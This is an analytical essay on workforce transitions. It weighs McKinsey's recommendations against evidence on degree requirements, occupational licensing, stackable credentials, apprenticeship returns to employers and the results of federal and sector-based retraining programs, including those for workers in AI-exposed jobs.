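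Removing degree requirements from job postings is easier than changing who gets hired. Cooper, in *How states can fight unreasonable college degree requirements*, cautioned that it was too early to say states were hiring more people without degrees. Brookings' *There's more to skills-based hiring than just removing degree requirements* calls removal the first and probably easiest step, and predicts little change if states stop there. Connecticut, for example, abolished degree preferences in the 1980s, yet in 2024 its governor signed another law to remove degree requirements.

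Maryland loosened the education requirements for more than half of its 38,000 roles, according to Governing, which cites work by the consulting firm Deloitte. From May to August 2022, the state hired 41 percent more people without degrees than in the same months of 2021, and 14 percent more people overall. The Wyoming Liberty Group (2026), an advocacy organization that wants Wyoming to do the same, believes Maryland is the only state that tracked such figures.

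Those two numbers mean that the share of hires without degrees rose by about a quarter (1.41 / 1.14 = 1.24), whatever its starting level. In the roles that Sigelman and colleagues studied, it rose by around 8 percent. Maryland's result looks much better, but it covers four months in an unusually tight labor market and has no comparison state. It is also measured against a year when the pandemic was still disrupting hiring.

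Opportunity@Work's *How the State of Maryland Expanded Access to State Jobs for STARs* also reports 34 percent more applicants without degrees in the first six months. STARs, short for "skilled through alternative routes", is the organization's name for workers with a high school diploma but no bachelor's degree. The increases in applicants and hires were similar, so much of the gain in hires may have come from people who had never applied before. If so, rewriting job postings does some good even if managers choose as they always have, provided the postings reach people who had ruled themselves out.

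### McKinsey's own programs

McKinsey has promoted this remedy for years. Its research on moving employers beyond screening by degree began in 2019, according to McKinsey's *Understanding how American workers progress to higher-wage jobs*. The firm later helped launch Opportunity@Work's publicity campaign, Tear the Paper Ceiling, and write the organization's five-year strategy. *Workforce in motion* is therefore recommending something McKinsey already sells and campaigns for. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but it makes outside evidence more important.

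McKinsey itself is the only source on the results. In an eight-week pilot with Colorado's personnel department, consultants followed the steps an applicant without a degree must take, trained human resources staff and rewrote job descriptions. McKinsey reports "a significant increase in skills-based job postings and hires" but gives no numbers. A similar project in Utah produced tool kits and a website.

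The firm also joined the Rework America Alliance, a Markle Foundation project to move unemployed low-wage workers into better jobs. McKinsey says it equipped more than 40 organizations there to hire on skills and remove less relevant degree requirements, but it doesn't report how many did so or whom they hired. McKinsey's *Taking a skills-based approach to building the future workforce* describes how the alliance's tool for finding job progressions went to career coaches at organizations such as Goodwill and the National Urban League. Coaches may be a more promising audience than employers, because they work with people who have to find new work and often don't know which jobs they could move into.

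A firm that spent years on these projects could have counted hires before and after, as Maryland did. Colorado would have been a good place to start because its pilot was short and the state keeps personnel records.

### Licenses that the law requires

Employers cannot waive the credential for the 38 percent of growing jobs where the law requires one. For many of these jobs, the credential is an occupational license, which workers need to do the job legally. States issue most of these licenses. Third Way's *Driving Without a Map* estimates that around a quarter of all jobs require a license, such as a truck driver's commercial license. McKinsey's higher figure for growing jobs is plausible because so much of the growth is in healthcare.

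Finding out which requirements are set by law can take some work. The Texas State Auditor's Office reviewed 336 series of state jobs and found that laws and regulations required a degree in 31, about 9 percent (*A Report on Expanding State Job Opportunities*, 2026). Agencies could in principle drop the degree themselves for the rest. The Texas figure covers only degrees in state jobs, so it doesn't contradict McKinsey's 38 percent, which includes every kind of legally required credential.

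Kutcher and Catlin ask states to "prune" their licensing rules but don't say which ones or how. A state can abolish a license, or keep it and cut the required hours of training. It can also replace the license with voluntary certification, so that anyone may do the work but only people who pass a test may use the title. Customers can then decide whether to pay more for a certified worker.

The Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity's *How State Governments Can Fight Degree Inflation* (2025) points out that several states require a bachelor's or master's degree for licensed jobs that other states open to people with less education. If clients in the more lenient states are no worse off, the extra degree is hard to justify. A state can check by comparing complaints, injuries and prices on the two sides of a border, where customers and wages are otherwise similar.

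A different reform is for states to recognize each other's licenses, so that licensed workers who move would not risk having to repeat training or take another exam. This would help an experienced nurse more than someone changing occupations, who usually has no license in the new occupation to transfer. Still, a license valid in more states is more useful, especially to people who live near a state line, which gives workers more reason to train for one.

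Pruning credential requirements has a drawback for transitioning workers that Kutcher and Catlin don't discuss. A license keeps some people out of an occupation, and with fewer competitors, those inside can usually charge more. Making entry easier should therefore bring in more workers and lower prices, but it may also hold down the pay that made the move attractive. In McKinsey's model, the credential condition would improve while the pay condition got worse. The effect on pay depends on how demanding the license is. Abolishing a month's training for home health aides would probably have little effect on their wages, which are already low, but dropping a master's degree requirement could lower wages much more.

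Safety is the main argument for keeping licenses. Most patients can't judge whether an aide knows how to take vital signs, and by the time they find out it may be too late. Bad reviews and lawsuits can discipline a careless house painter, but they are poor protection when one mistake can kill someone. But if a license makes care scarce or expensive, some people will go without care or rely on an untrained relative, and counts of the license's benefits don't include them.

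Licenses can also help workers who face discrimination. An employer with little reliable information about applicants may fall back on stereotypes about race or sex, and a license is proof of competence that a prejudiced employer will find harder to dismiss. Evidence from voluntary credentials is consistent with this. Rao and colleagues estimate that a year after earning a non-degree credential, Black workers earn $2,116 more than comparable people without one, Hispanic workers about $1,700 more and White workers about $1,100 more. Women gain $1,600 and men $916. But after five years Asian workers gain the most, $3,729, so discrimination is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

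Passing the exam provides most of the evidence that a worker is competent, so a state could keep the exam and cut the compulsory classroom hours. This would save workers months without pay. The hours should stay where people can only learn to do the job safely under supervision.

### Short credentials that add up

The other request to states is to make credentials modular and stackable, which means splitting a long course into parts that each earn a certificate. The dishwasher in Kutcher and Catlin's example could train for a month, start work as a home health aide, and later count that month toward the nursing assistant credential that many employers prefer. Without stacking, the dishwasher might have to repeat the same material.

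Earning certificates one at a time suits people who can't afford a long stretch without wages. But it only works if the first certificate is worth having by itself, because many workers will stop there. They may move, run out of money or be too tired to study after a shift.

On average, short credentials raise pay a little. Rao and colleagues compared people who earned a non-degree credential with similar people who didn't, and found first-year gains of $916 for men and $1,600 for women. Matching can account for age, occupation and earlier pay, but probably not for ambition, so some of the gain may be due to the ambition of people who sign up rather than the credential. Both gains are much smaller than the $12,400 that workers gained when they got a job that used to require a degree. The two figures measure different things, but a certificate that doesn't lead to a new job is unlikely to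 replace the income of someone who has lost their job.

Many credentials also bring little benefit, which the average doesn't show. By 2024 Americans could choose from more than 1.1 million credentials. The Burning Glass Institute's index covers about 23,000 of the most common, and research based on it finds that only about one in eight leads to a meaningful improvement in pay or career. In project management, the ten best credentials have estimated gains of $7,400 to $10,000. Gains of that size could help administrative assistants, but two of the ten are graduate certificates, which are normally for people who already have a bachelor's degree.

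Certificates seem to help people without degrees most in a few technical fields. Rao and colleagues estimate that a relevant certificate raises the likelihood of being hired by about 23 percent for information security engineers and 14 percent for pharmacy aides. Many retail workers could become pharmacy aides, but security engineering jobs are mostly out of their reach, and a short course will not qualify a cashier for one.

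Asking employers to demand fewer credentials conflicts somewhat with asking colleges to supply more. If short certificates become common, employers may start to ask for them in jobs that never needed any, as they did with degrees. The two requests are compatible only if the certificates teach something the job requires or give a manager a reason to pick someone without a degree. The lack of any link between asking for credentials and hiring people who hold them suggests that many employers aren't using them that way yet.

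Kutcher and Catlin also want colleges and training agencies to publish what their graduates earn, which would help workers avoid the seven in eight. Simple averages could mislead, because a certificate that attracts well-paid managers will show high earnings even if it doesn't raise their pay. An assistant deciding whether to enroll needs to know what people in similar jobs earned before and after the course, and what similar people who didn't take it earned over the same period.

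## How could employers move their own staff into growing roles?

Companies that can't find enough qualified applicants could also consider the people they are about to lay off. Kutcher and Catlin give the example of a company that lays off administrative staff in one division while advertising for project coordinators in another, and write that it has "created its own talent shortage." They want employers to build apprenticeships for existing workers, so that administrative staff like these could train for the openings.

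This mistake is easy to make because the layoff saves money in one division's budget while the recruiting costs come out of another's, so neither manager has much reason to call the other.

An assistant would probably need less training to become a project coordinator than a project manager. Coordinators usually work under a project manager and spend more time on scheduling and documentation, which assistants already do. Software is taking over those tasks, though, so an employer should check that the coordinator's job will last before training anyone for it.

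Kutcher and Catlin don't describe a procedure, but a company would have to do something like this:

1. Forecast, for all divisions together, which roles will shrink and which will grow, early enough to train people before their jobs end.
2. List the skills the growing role requires and compare them with what employees in the shrinking role can actually do.
3. Ask for volunteers and test them on a sample of the work.
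4. Put the best candidates on live projects beside an experienced coordinator, with classes in whatever they can't pick up that way.
5. Move them into the vacancies, which the company has to hold open or cover temporarily in the meantime.

Many companies lack the information to compare skills. Seramount, which sells workforce research, found in *Towards a New Skills Paradigm* (2026) that 55 percent of organizations were mapping skills to jobs but only 40 percent to individuals. A company that has mapped only its jobs knows that coordinators must forecast costs, but not which assistants can do it.

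The number of openings is a harder limit. A company that no longer needs 100 assistants may need only ten coordinators, and many of the growing jobs are with other employers. A hospital group could train its billing clerks to work with patients, but a bank that closes its back office has no such jobs to offer. In 2022, McKinsey found that 80 percent of job changes involved a new employer, and called this a missed opportunity for companies. If the same share held for the 11 million forced moves, only about 2 million would happen within the same company. This estimate is rough because many people in the earlier study presumably chose to move.

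### What apprenticeships cost and return

An apprenticeship combines a paid job with planned training in one occupation. To register one with the federal government or a state agency, a US employer has to provide at least 2,000 hours of supervised work, about a year full-time, and 144 hours of instruction. Pay has to rise during the program, and apprentices who finish receive an industry-recognized credential. Employers can give credit for experience, which shortens the program for people who already know part of the job.

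The best-known evaluation covers the American Apprenticeship Initiative, a $175 million federal program that began in 2015 and brought apprenticeships into fields such as healthcare and information technology. Fifty-three percent of its apprentices already worked for the employer that trained them. Kuehn, Mills De La Rosa and colleagues (2022), in *Do Employers Earn Positive Returns to Investments in Apprenticeship*, surveyed 68 of the employers. Each employer considered one apprentice who had finished and estimated that person's productivity at each stage as a percentage of a fully qualified worker's. The researchers valued the apprentice's output by multiplying that percentage by a qualified worker's pay.

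On the middle estimate, the median employer paid the apprentice about $11,300 more than the apprentice's work was worth. After adding tuition, mentors' time, registration and wasted materials, the median employer had a net cost of about $16,800 by the end of training. Tuition was a small part of this cost for most employers, and 26 of the 68 paid none. Thirteen employers reported that mentors lost no productivity while teaching, which is hard to believe.

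Five years after apprentices finished training, the median employer had earned $1.44 for every dollar spent. That figure depends on benefits that are very hard to measure. Kuehn and colleagues asked employers to value ten of them, such as loyalty, lower turnover and a better supply of skilled staff. Each could be valued at anything from zero to twice the apprentice's gain in productivity. Loyalty and lower turnover overlap heavily, so adding them together probably counts some of the benefit twice.

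Without these ratings, the median employer lost about $4,900 per apprentice over the whole period, and 44 percent of employers broke even. With them, the median employer gained $17,800 per apprentice, and 68 percent broke even. Leaving the ratings out would understate the benefits, because lower turnover does save money. But most of the later benefits are projections, since few apprentices had finished long before the survey.

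The employers were also a favorable sample. The organizations that received the federal grants nominated them, and on average 86 percent of the employers' apprentices completed the program, compared with about 70 percent across the initiative and 51 percent nationally.

*Building an Evidence Base for the Business Case for Apprenticeships*, a Brookings review by Goger, Dec and Schribman (2026), compares these results with studies of individual states.

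| Program | Employers | Return per dollar | Broke even by the end of training | Broke even later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Apprenticeship Initiative | 68 | $1.44 after five years | 38% | 68% within five years |
| Kansas | 18 | $1.06 after one year, $2.49 after five | 56% | 67% within five years |
| North Carolina | 42 | $1.74 at completion | 86% | 94% within two years |
| South Carolina (adults) | 121 | $1.32 after five years | Not stated | On average, about five years after hiring |

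The South Carolina return is an average, and the others are medians. The results differ more than the table shows, because only the first row includes the hard-to-measure benefits. On direct benefits alone, the median employer in the federal program never recovered its money, while the median employer in North Carolina had a net gain of 74 cents per dollar spent by the time training ended. Programs called apprenticeships range from six-month placements to four-year applied degrees, so Goger and colleagues advise against using any average to predict one employer's return.

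Hollenbeck (2024), in *The Return on Investment (ROI) to Employers from Registered Apprenticeships*, is more confident. He puts the return at $1.40 to $1.90 per dollar and infers that companies train too little. But these returns come from companies that chose to train, and others may not have trained because they expected lower returns. Hollenbeck also co-wrote the federal evaluation, so the two sources are not fully independent.

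Healthcare is a particular concern because McKinsey expects much of the growth there. When training ended, the median healthcare employer's costs in the federal program exceeded its benefits by about $21,000, even counting the hard-to-measure benefits.

### Is training cheaper than hiring an outsider?

Kutcher and Catlin claim that training costs less than hiring a credentialed outsider. The return on training doesn't show whether they are right, because an employer could lose money on an apprentice and still lose less than it would have by hiring the outsider. Goger and colleagues found that few studies estimate the cost of hiring an outsider instead, although employers clearly think about it. One technology employer told them that he wanted to "fail cheaper", because outside hires often didn't work out and were expensive to replace.

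The World Economic Forum (2026) cites a poll of 3,000 human resources leaders by the Adecco Group and LHH, in which 73 percent of those whose organizations track rehiring costs said that firing and rehiring costs more than redeployment. Adecco and LHH have a commercial interest in redeployment. The answers are also opinions about costs rather than accounting data, though these respondents had figures they could consult.

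The example below compares the two options for one assistant whose current job is ending. The $16,800 total for training and lost output is the median from Kuehn and colleagues, but the split between them is approximate. The other amounts are assumptions. In the example, one in ten people leaves soon after starting the new job, about the rate among people who completed apprenticeships, and each departure means another outside hire at $14,000.

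| Cost | Retrain the assistant | Hire an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | $0 | $10,000 |
| Severance for the assistant | $0 | $8,000 |
| Tuition, mentoring and other training | $5,500 | $0 |
| Output lost while learning | $11,300 | $4,000 |
| Replacing people who leave (10% of $14,000) | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| **Total** | **$18,200** | **$23,400** |

Retraining saves $5,200 here. If *q* is the chance that the company loses the assistant during or soon after training, retraining costs $16,800 + $14,000*q*. It breaks even at $23,400, when *q* is about 47 percent.

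That leaves a reasonable margin for employers like those in the survey. If 86 percent finish and 90 percent of those stay, the company loses about 23 percent of the people it starts training. The loss rises to 37 percent at the initiative's overall completion rate and to 54 percent at the national rate, which is past the break-even point. If the company also had to pay severance to everyone it lost, the break-even point would fall to 30 percent.

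US law generally doesn't require severance, and without it, hiring the outsider is $2,800 cheaper than retraining. Even with severance, the two options cost almost the same if recruiting a good coordinator costs $5,000. So the case for retraining is weakest when plenty of qualified people are looking for work, which may also be when companies are laying off the most assistants.

The length of the training makes an even bigger difference. In programs of a year or less, the median employer had a net cost of about $7,500 by the end. At that cost, retraining is cheaper even if every assistant leaves and the company has to hire outsiders. In programs of one to three years, the median net cost was $23,700, which makes retraining slightly more expensive even if everyone stays. Kutcher and Catlin's claim therefore looks right for McKinsey's direct pathways, which take under six months, but doubtful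 for many of the winding ones, which can take up to two years.

The example leaves out differences in pay and ability. A credentialed outsider may cost more every year, or may be much better at the job. An assistant who knows the company's people and systems may be worth more than one who learned the same skills elsewhere. A manager would have to weigh these differences case by case.

### Why companies hesitate to train

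Even when retraining looks cheaper, a rival that paid nothing for the training can hire the new coordinator away. The economist Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) gives the classic account of this problem. It distinguishes general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which is useful only to the employer that provides it.

Suppose training raises the value of the assistant's work from $50,000 to $60,000 a year at any company that runs projects. A rival can offer close to $60,000. The employer has to match the offer or lose the worker, and either way it gets nothing back for the training. Becker concluded that in a competitive market, workers have to pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn. An employer will help pay for specific training, such as how to use its own purchasing system, because no rival will pay extra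 for that skill.

Most of what a coordinator learns is general, meaning it is also useful to other employers. The same is true of the "essential" skills that Ramírez and colleagues recommend. They recommend these skills because they widen a worker's career options, but those options include working for a competitor.

Retraining existing staff is harder to finance through low trainee wages, as Becker describes, than training newcomers. Someone straight out of school may accept such wages, but an assistant with ten years' service and a family is much less likely to, and a direct pathway by definition involves no loss of income. Apprentices in the federal survey started at an average of $18.89 an hour, and Kuehn and colleagues suggest that this pay was fairly high because many already worked for the employer.

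Yet companies do pay for general training, most famously in Germany's apprenticeship system. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered an explanation in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998) and *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999). Because changing jobs takes effort and rivals can't easily see how good another company's employee is, wages may rise by less than productivity. If the assistant's annual output rises by $10,000 but competition raises the wage by only $6,000, the employer keeps $4,000 a year and recovers $16,800 in a little over four years.

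In the federal survey, employers rated former apprentices as 17 percent more productive than colleagues with similar time in the job, and paid them about 11 percent more ($27.75 an hour compared with $25.02). This roughly fits Acemoglu and Pischke's theory, which depends on a gap between productivity and pay. But employers gained an average of only about $2,100 per apprentice in the first year after training, and the median gain was zero. Some employers keep part of the benefit, while at the typical one all of it goes to the worker as pay, as Becker would expect.

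Acemoglu and Pischke also show that the same economy can settle into a pattern where employers train a lot because workers seldom quit, or one where employers train little because workers quit often. The United States looks closer to the second pattern, which no employer can change alone.

This creates a conflict among McKinsey's proposals. Portable credentials and skills-based hiring help other employers recognize what a worker can do. This benefits workers but weakens the advantage that made their own employer willing to pay for the training. Registered apprenticeships are a clear example because they must end in a credential that the whole industry accepts.

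McKinsey responds to the worry about staff leaving by saying that people will move anyway. In a press release carried by Zawya, Sven Smit, then chair of the McKinsey Global Institute, argued that companies should become known as good places to learn, so that they attract talent as well as lose it. That may work for a large company with a reputation to build, but a 60-person firm that loses its only trained coordinator has less to gain from being well known.

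About two-thirds of Swiss companies that train apprentices at least recover their costs by the end of the training, largely by giving apprentices productive work early, according to Goger and colleagues. In the US federal program, only 13 percent of employers did so, counting direct benefits alone. To start productive work early, an assistant could take over a real project's schedule in the first week, under supervision, instead of practicing on invented projects. Goger and colleagues think apprenticeships suit employers that struggle to hire skilled people or whose work takes a long time to learn, but see little reason for them where skilled workers are easy to find.

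### Do companies that adopt AI retrain people, and how would anyone know?

Recent surveys cover headcount more than retraining. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents to McKinsey's previous AI survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, 14 percent said it had, and two-thirds saw little or no change in total employment.

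That is reassuring about the number of jobs, but it doesn't show what happened to the people who held them. The company in Kutcher and Catlin's example could lay off ten assistants and hire ten coordinators, and its number of jobs would stay the same.

In the Adecco and LHH poll, 22 percent of human resources leaders named AI and digital change as a top driver of layoffs. More than three-quarters believed that better redeployment and internal mobility would reduce the need for layoffs, but over half of that group said they lacked the infrastructure for it. These answers suggest that many companies lay people off without a working way to move them into other roles, though the answers don't show what share of affected workers were retrained.

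According to Estrada, the McKinsey Global Institute recommends measuring moves into new roles, vacancies filled internally and how workers fare. These measures would help to fill this gap. Managers may learn little from AI cost savings alone, because big companies report cost savings or new revenue from only 3 percent of their AI projects, according to Stoller's *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (2026).

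Companies need to define each measure carefully. They should report moves into new roles as a share of the people affected, because 30 moves is a good result if 40 jobs have ended but a poor one if 400 have. The share of vacancies filled internally includes ordinary promotions, and it can rise just because a company has stopped hiring from outside. A company with 100 assistants could move two of them into its only two coordinator vacancies and lay off the other 98, and its share of those vacancies filled internally would still be 100 percent.

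How workers fare is the most important of the three and the hardest to track, because people who are laid off are no longer on the payroll. The company would have to ask them a year later what they were doing and earning. It would also need a comparison to tell how much of any change in earnings came from the training. Annual earnings in the American Apprenticeship Initiative rose 49 percent, from $35,408 in the year before the program to about $52,876 in the year after, according to Abt Associates' *Apprenticeships Help Workers, Employers*. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, as wages rose and people gained experience. Urban Institute's *The Impact of Registered and Unregistered Apprenticeship Summary* (2025) estimates the effect of the training itself, and finds that unregistered apprenticeships raised earnings in the ninth quarter by about $3,400.

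Neely suggests that employers also ask who could move into the roles they will need, how long it would take and who would fund the gap. Few US companies seem ready to answer with figures. Goger and colleagues cite a North Carolina survey of 280 employers with apprentices, in which only 32 percent regularly analyzed their program's finances, although 82 percent were satisfied with its financial effects.

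Companies can learn to track the costs and benefits of training. When researchers first surveyed Swiss employers about the costs and benefits of apprenticeships in 2000, almost none kept track of them. The researchers published their methods in terms managers could use, and in less than a decade about 40 percent of participating firms had set up their own monitoring.

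## Does retraining get displaced workers into better jobs?

Many of the growing jobs are with other employers, so most transitioning workers can't count on their current employer to train them. They would have to train at a college, a public training agency or a nonprofit, often before they have a new job offer.

Ramírez and colleagues sort the skills worth learning into three types. "Essential" skills widen a worker's career options, "enabling" skills open up better-paid jobs, and "empowering" skills prepare people for work that keeps changing. The assistant who wants to manage projects illustrates the difference, although McKinsey might sort the examples differently. Dealing with stakeholders is probably an essential skill, because it is useful in many occupations. Forecasting and quality management would be enabling skills, because the assistant needs them to get a project manager's pay.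 A willingness to learn new software every year would be an empowering skill.

The evidence for the empowering skills is growing employer demand. Demand for AI fluency, the ability to use and manage AI tools, has grown 11-fold since 2022. Demand for adaptability has grown fivefold, and demand for resilience, curiosity and willingness to learn has tripled. The McKinsey Global Institute earlier put the growth in demand for AI fluency at nearly sevenfold in two years, and McKinsey's *AI fluency* puts it at almost 14-fold in three. The three figures cover different periods and may be based on different lists of skills.

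A small increase can produce a large multiple when the starting number is small. If one job posting in 1,000 mentioned AI fluency in 2022, an 11-fold increase would still leave about 99 percent of postings without it. The institute estimated that about eight million people, or around 5 percent of employees, work in occupations where employers ask for at least one AI-related skill in job postings.

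These counts also don't show whether a skill raises pay. Employers advertise for skills they find scarce or fashionable and leave out those they take for granted. Mentions of routine writing and research are falling, for example, although the institute considers both still essential for much of the workforce. Pay also depends on how many people have the skill. If most office workers can learn to use AI tools in a few weeks, AI fluency may become like typing, which clerks needed to get hired but which didn't earn them a raise. To find out whether a skill raises pay, researchers would have to compare similar people in the same job with and without it, or teach it to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves' later pay.

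It also isn't clear how a college would teach adaptability and curiosity, or how an employer would check for them. A Miami Herald column says a similar list from the staffing firm Randstad "sounds like a list of desirable traits, not a transition plan." That criticism seems fair to McKinsey's list too, except for AI fluency, which an employer can test by giving an applicant a task and an AI tool.

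More than 70 percent of workers (about 110 million people) may need what Ramírez and colleagues call "reinvention", in which new tasks fill over six hours of a 40-hour week. Most would stay in their occupations and could learn the new tasks at work. The studies below are about people who had lost a job or wanted a better one, so they are a poor guide to how well the 110 million would manage.

### Designing courses backward from jobs

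Kutcher and Catlin want colleges and training agencies to design programs "backward" from what growing occupations require. Colleges more often start from the courses and teachers they already have. Kutcher and Catlin don't spell out the steps, but a college could first ask local employers what a new project coordinator has to do in the first few months. It would then write a test of those tasks and teach what students need to pass it. A course for former assistants could skip calendars and meeting notes, which they already know, and spend the time on forecasting costs.

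A growing occupation may be a bad one to train for. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014 is the main federal source of money for retraining. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, cite an estimate by the economist David Deming that about 40 percent of WIOA participants end up in low-wage support jobs that are in high demand, such as nursing assistant. A college that chose its programs by job growth alone would train even more people for these jobs. It should also consider what a job pays and what other jobs it can lead to.

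Publishing graduates' earnings, as Kutcher and Catlin ask programs to do, could help students avoid such jobs. WIOA participants can choose from more than 75,000 programs without comparable data on how well they work, so almost any accurate figure would be an improvement. But a trial of Per Scholas, a nonprofit that began in the Bronx and trains low-income adults for information technology jobs, shows how much raw averages can mislead.

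The people in that trial had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before they applied. Two years later, those with a place in the program were earning $19,343, a 79 percent increase, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). But applicants who had lost the lottery for a place were earning $14,680 by then, so the program added $4,663, and nearly half of the increase would have happened without it.

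This pattern is common because people tend to sign up for training just after their earnings have fallen, and many would have recovered without training. Economists call this fall the Ashenfelter dip. Publishing raw earnings also gives colleges a reason to admit people who would have done well anyway and turn away the 58-year-old clerk, since that is the easiest way to improve the figure.

### What has federal training achieved?

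The largest experiment on federal training tested WIOA's predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act (WIA). For Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018), researchers randomly chose 28 local areas and enrolled more than 35,000 job seekers between late 2011 and early 2013. They drew lots to decide what each person could get from the program:

- the basic services open to everyone, such as a room with computers and job listings
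- the basic services plus "intensive" help, such as career counseling and skills assessments
- all of this plus money for training

Over the next 30 months, people who could get training money earned no more than people who could get only the basic services and intensive help. The first group earned a little less while studying and didn't make it up later, so over that period the training was a net cost to them and to taxpayers. Only 41 percent of those who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

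Mathematica calls this evidence inconclusive because the experiment barely changed who got trained. Half of the people with access to WIA training money enrolled in training, but so did 41 percent of those who could get only the intensive help, using their own money or other funds. If training raised each trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter, this nine-point gap in enrollment would make average pay in the two groups differ by only $90 a quarter, or about 2 percent, which is easy to miss.

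Wilson (2019), in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA*, makes the same objection for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for more training. Wilson points out that 27 percent of the people with access to WIA training money completed a vocational credential, compared with 22 percent of those without it. Wilson is right that comparing these groups can't settle whether training works. But the comparison raises a different problem for anyone who wants to subsidize training, because it suggests that about seven in ten of the people whose training WIA paid for would have trained without its money. WIA paid for the training of 31 percent of those eligible, but enrollment rose by only nine percentage points.

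The intensive help did better. According to surveys, people who could get it earned about $7,100 more over 30 months than people with basic services alone. In official records, the difference was $3,300 over three years. The second figure is more reliable because it covers everyone in the experiment and doesn't depend on memory. The benefits exceeded the costs on either figure. The gain is surprisingly large for an average of 27 extra minutes with a counselor, plus some workshops and assessments. For the roughly 1.5 million workers with a direct pathway, advice on where to apply may be more useful than a course.

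Thirty months may also be too short to judge training. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) studied laid-off workers who went back to school, some of them with WIA funding. More than half of the WIA group had worked in manufacturing, and their earnings gains appeared likely to keep growing after the study ended.

Much the same may be true of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Jacobs and Canedy note that it has a reputation as a policy failure but that its retraining can take years to pay off. They also cite a 2024 study by Benjamin Hyman and co-authors, who found that the program's wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who accept a lower-paid job, may get people back to work sooner and raise their total earnings over the long run. That finding supports a different remedy from retraining.

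Jacobs and Canedy's own study covers about 23 million periods of participation in WIOA programs, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Only about 5 percent included any training, and the rest involved lighter help, such as job matching. Where the records were good enough to tell, 45 percent of participants went back to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. That may suit someone who is between jobs, but it would be a bad result for someone whose occupation is disappearing, such as a mail sorter.

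The trained participants left their old fields more often. Many had been cashiers or customer-service representatives, and more of them ended up in healthcare. Over 75 percent earned more than before, after inflation. But only 39 percent moved into work with fewer routine mental tasks, and 29 percent into work with fewer routine manual ones. The most common new job by far was truck driver, at 16 percent. Ramírez and colleagues expect transportation and logistics to be among the groups losing the most jobs, so some of these drivers may have to change occupations again.

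These percentages probably overstate the program's success. Jacobs and Canedy's full measure of success required earnings from both before and after training, so it left out people who trained and then found no work. Fewer than 8 percent of the training records had enough information for this measure.

### Training for one industry

The best results come from sector-based training, which employers help design for particular jobs in one industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations of such programs, with 6,465 participants in total. Each program screened its applicants, and the researchers then assigned places by lottery among those who passed. The effects in the table are averages over everyone offered a place, including those who dropped out.

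| Evaluation | Participants | Length of training | Earnings gain in year two | Latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | 1,014 adults in three programs | 2 to about 20 weeks | 29% | Not followed further |
| WorkAdvance | 2,564 adults at four sites | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 11% after five to six years |
| Year Up | 2,544 people aged 18 to 24 | One year, half of it an internship | 39% | 30% in year seven |
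| Project QUEST | About 340 adults, largely Hispanic women | One to three years of college courses | Many still in training | Between 12% and 34% in year eleven |

The year-seven figure for Year Up, $8,251 a year, comes from Arnold Ventures (2026). The other effects are from Katz and colleagues. The QUEST entry is the range they give for the latest results of the three longer evaluations together. The number of QUEST participants is the total minus the other samples.

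These are large effects for training programs, and the gains in older programs usually faded within a few years. But Per Scholas, one of four organizations that ran the WorkAdvance model, produced most of the long-term gain. In the sixth year, its trainees earned $6,281 (20 percent) more than the control group, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of the WorkAdvance study*. MDRC, the research organization that ran the trial, found no statistically significant effect on earnings in 2017 and 2018 at the other three sites.

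Per Scholas had years of experience with sector training and had already done well in the first evaluation in the table. Two of the other organizations, in Tulsa and northeast Ohio, more or less built their programs for the trial. The fourth, St. Nicks Alliance in Brooklyn, had a decade of experience with vocational training but not with this model. It trained people for environmental cleanup work and had little effect on their earnings even in the second year.

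Even at Per Scholas, the earnings gain shrank from over $5,000 a year in years seven and eight to about $2,500 in year nine and $2,000 in year ten, when it was no longer statistically significant. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that paid for the long follow-up, says the control group may have caught up, or the drop may be due to chance, because people's earnings spread out over time and make the estimates less precise. Over the ten years, trainees still earned about $42,000 more than the control group, and the program costs about $8,000 per person in 2025 dollars.

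### Retraining people from jobs exposed to AI

The sector trials began before generative AI existed. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) used federal records to study trainees whose old occupations were exposed to AI, meaning that software could do many of the tasks. The most common of these occupations were customer-service representative, cashier and office clerk, and McKinsey expects similar workers to move to other jobs. An interview about the study, published by Harvard (2025), lists movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers among the least exposed workers. McKinsey's list of shrinking jobs includes packagers because its forecast also covers work done by robots.

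Because people were not assigned to training at random, the researchers paired each trainee with someone who got only job-search help, left the program in the same year and came from the same broad group of occupations with a similar exposure to AI. Among the people who met these criteria, they chose the one most similar in age, education, income, location and several other characteristics. This produced about 108,000 pairs. In the nine months after the program, trainees from jobs exposed to AI earned around $1,470 (about 14 percent) more per quarter than their matches.

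In the newest version of the paper, which adds data for 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for these workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. The older figure is compatible with the disappointing results of the WIA experiment, which probably would not have detected an effect of that size.

The newer figure is $12,000 a year, about double what Per Scholas achieved in its better years, but there are reasons to doubt that training caused all of it. Caseworkers decide who gets training and may favor the people they think will succeed. Matching can't fully correct for this selection or for differences in how much people want a new career. The main estimate also includes only people with earnings in every quarter, although Hyman and colleagues got nearly the same result when they relaxed this rule.

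The gain could also have grown because people without training did worse. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of all WIOA participants who improved their combined score for pay and routine work fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023, and nearly all participants had no training. The two studies use different samples, so this is only a possibility. If it is right, training may have protected people from a worse job market without becoming more effective.

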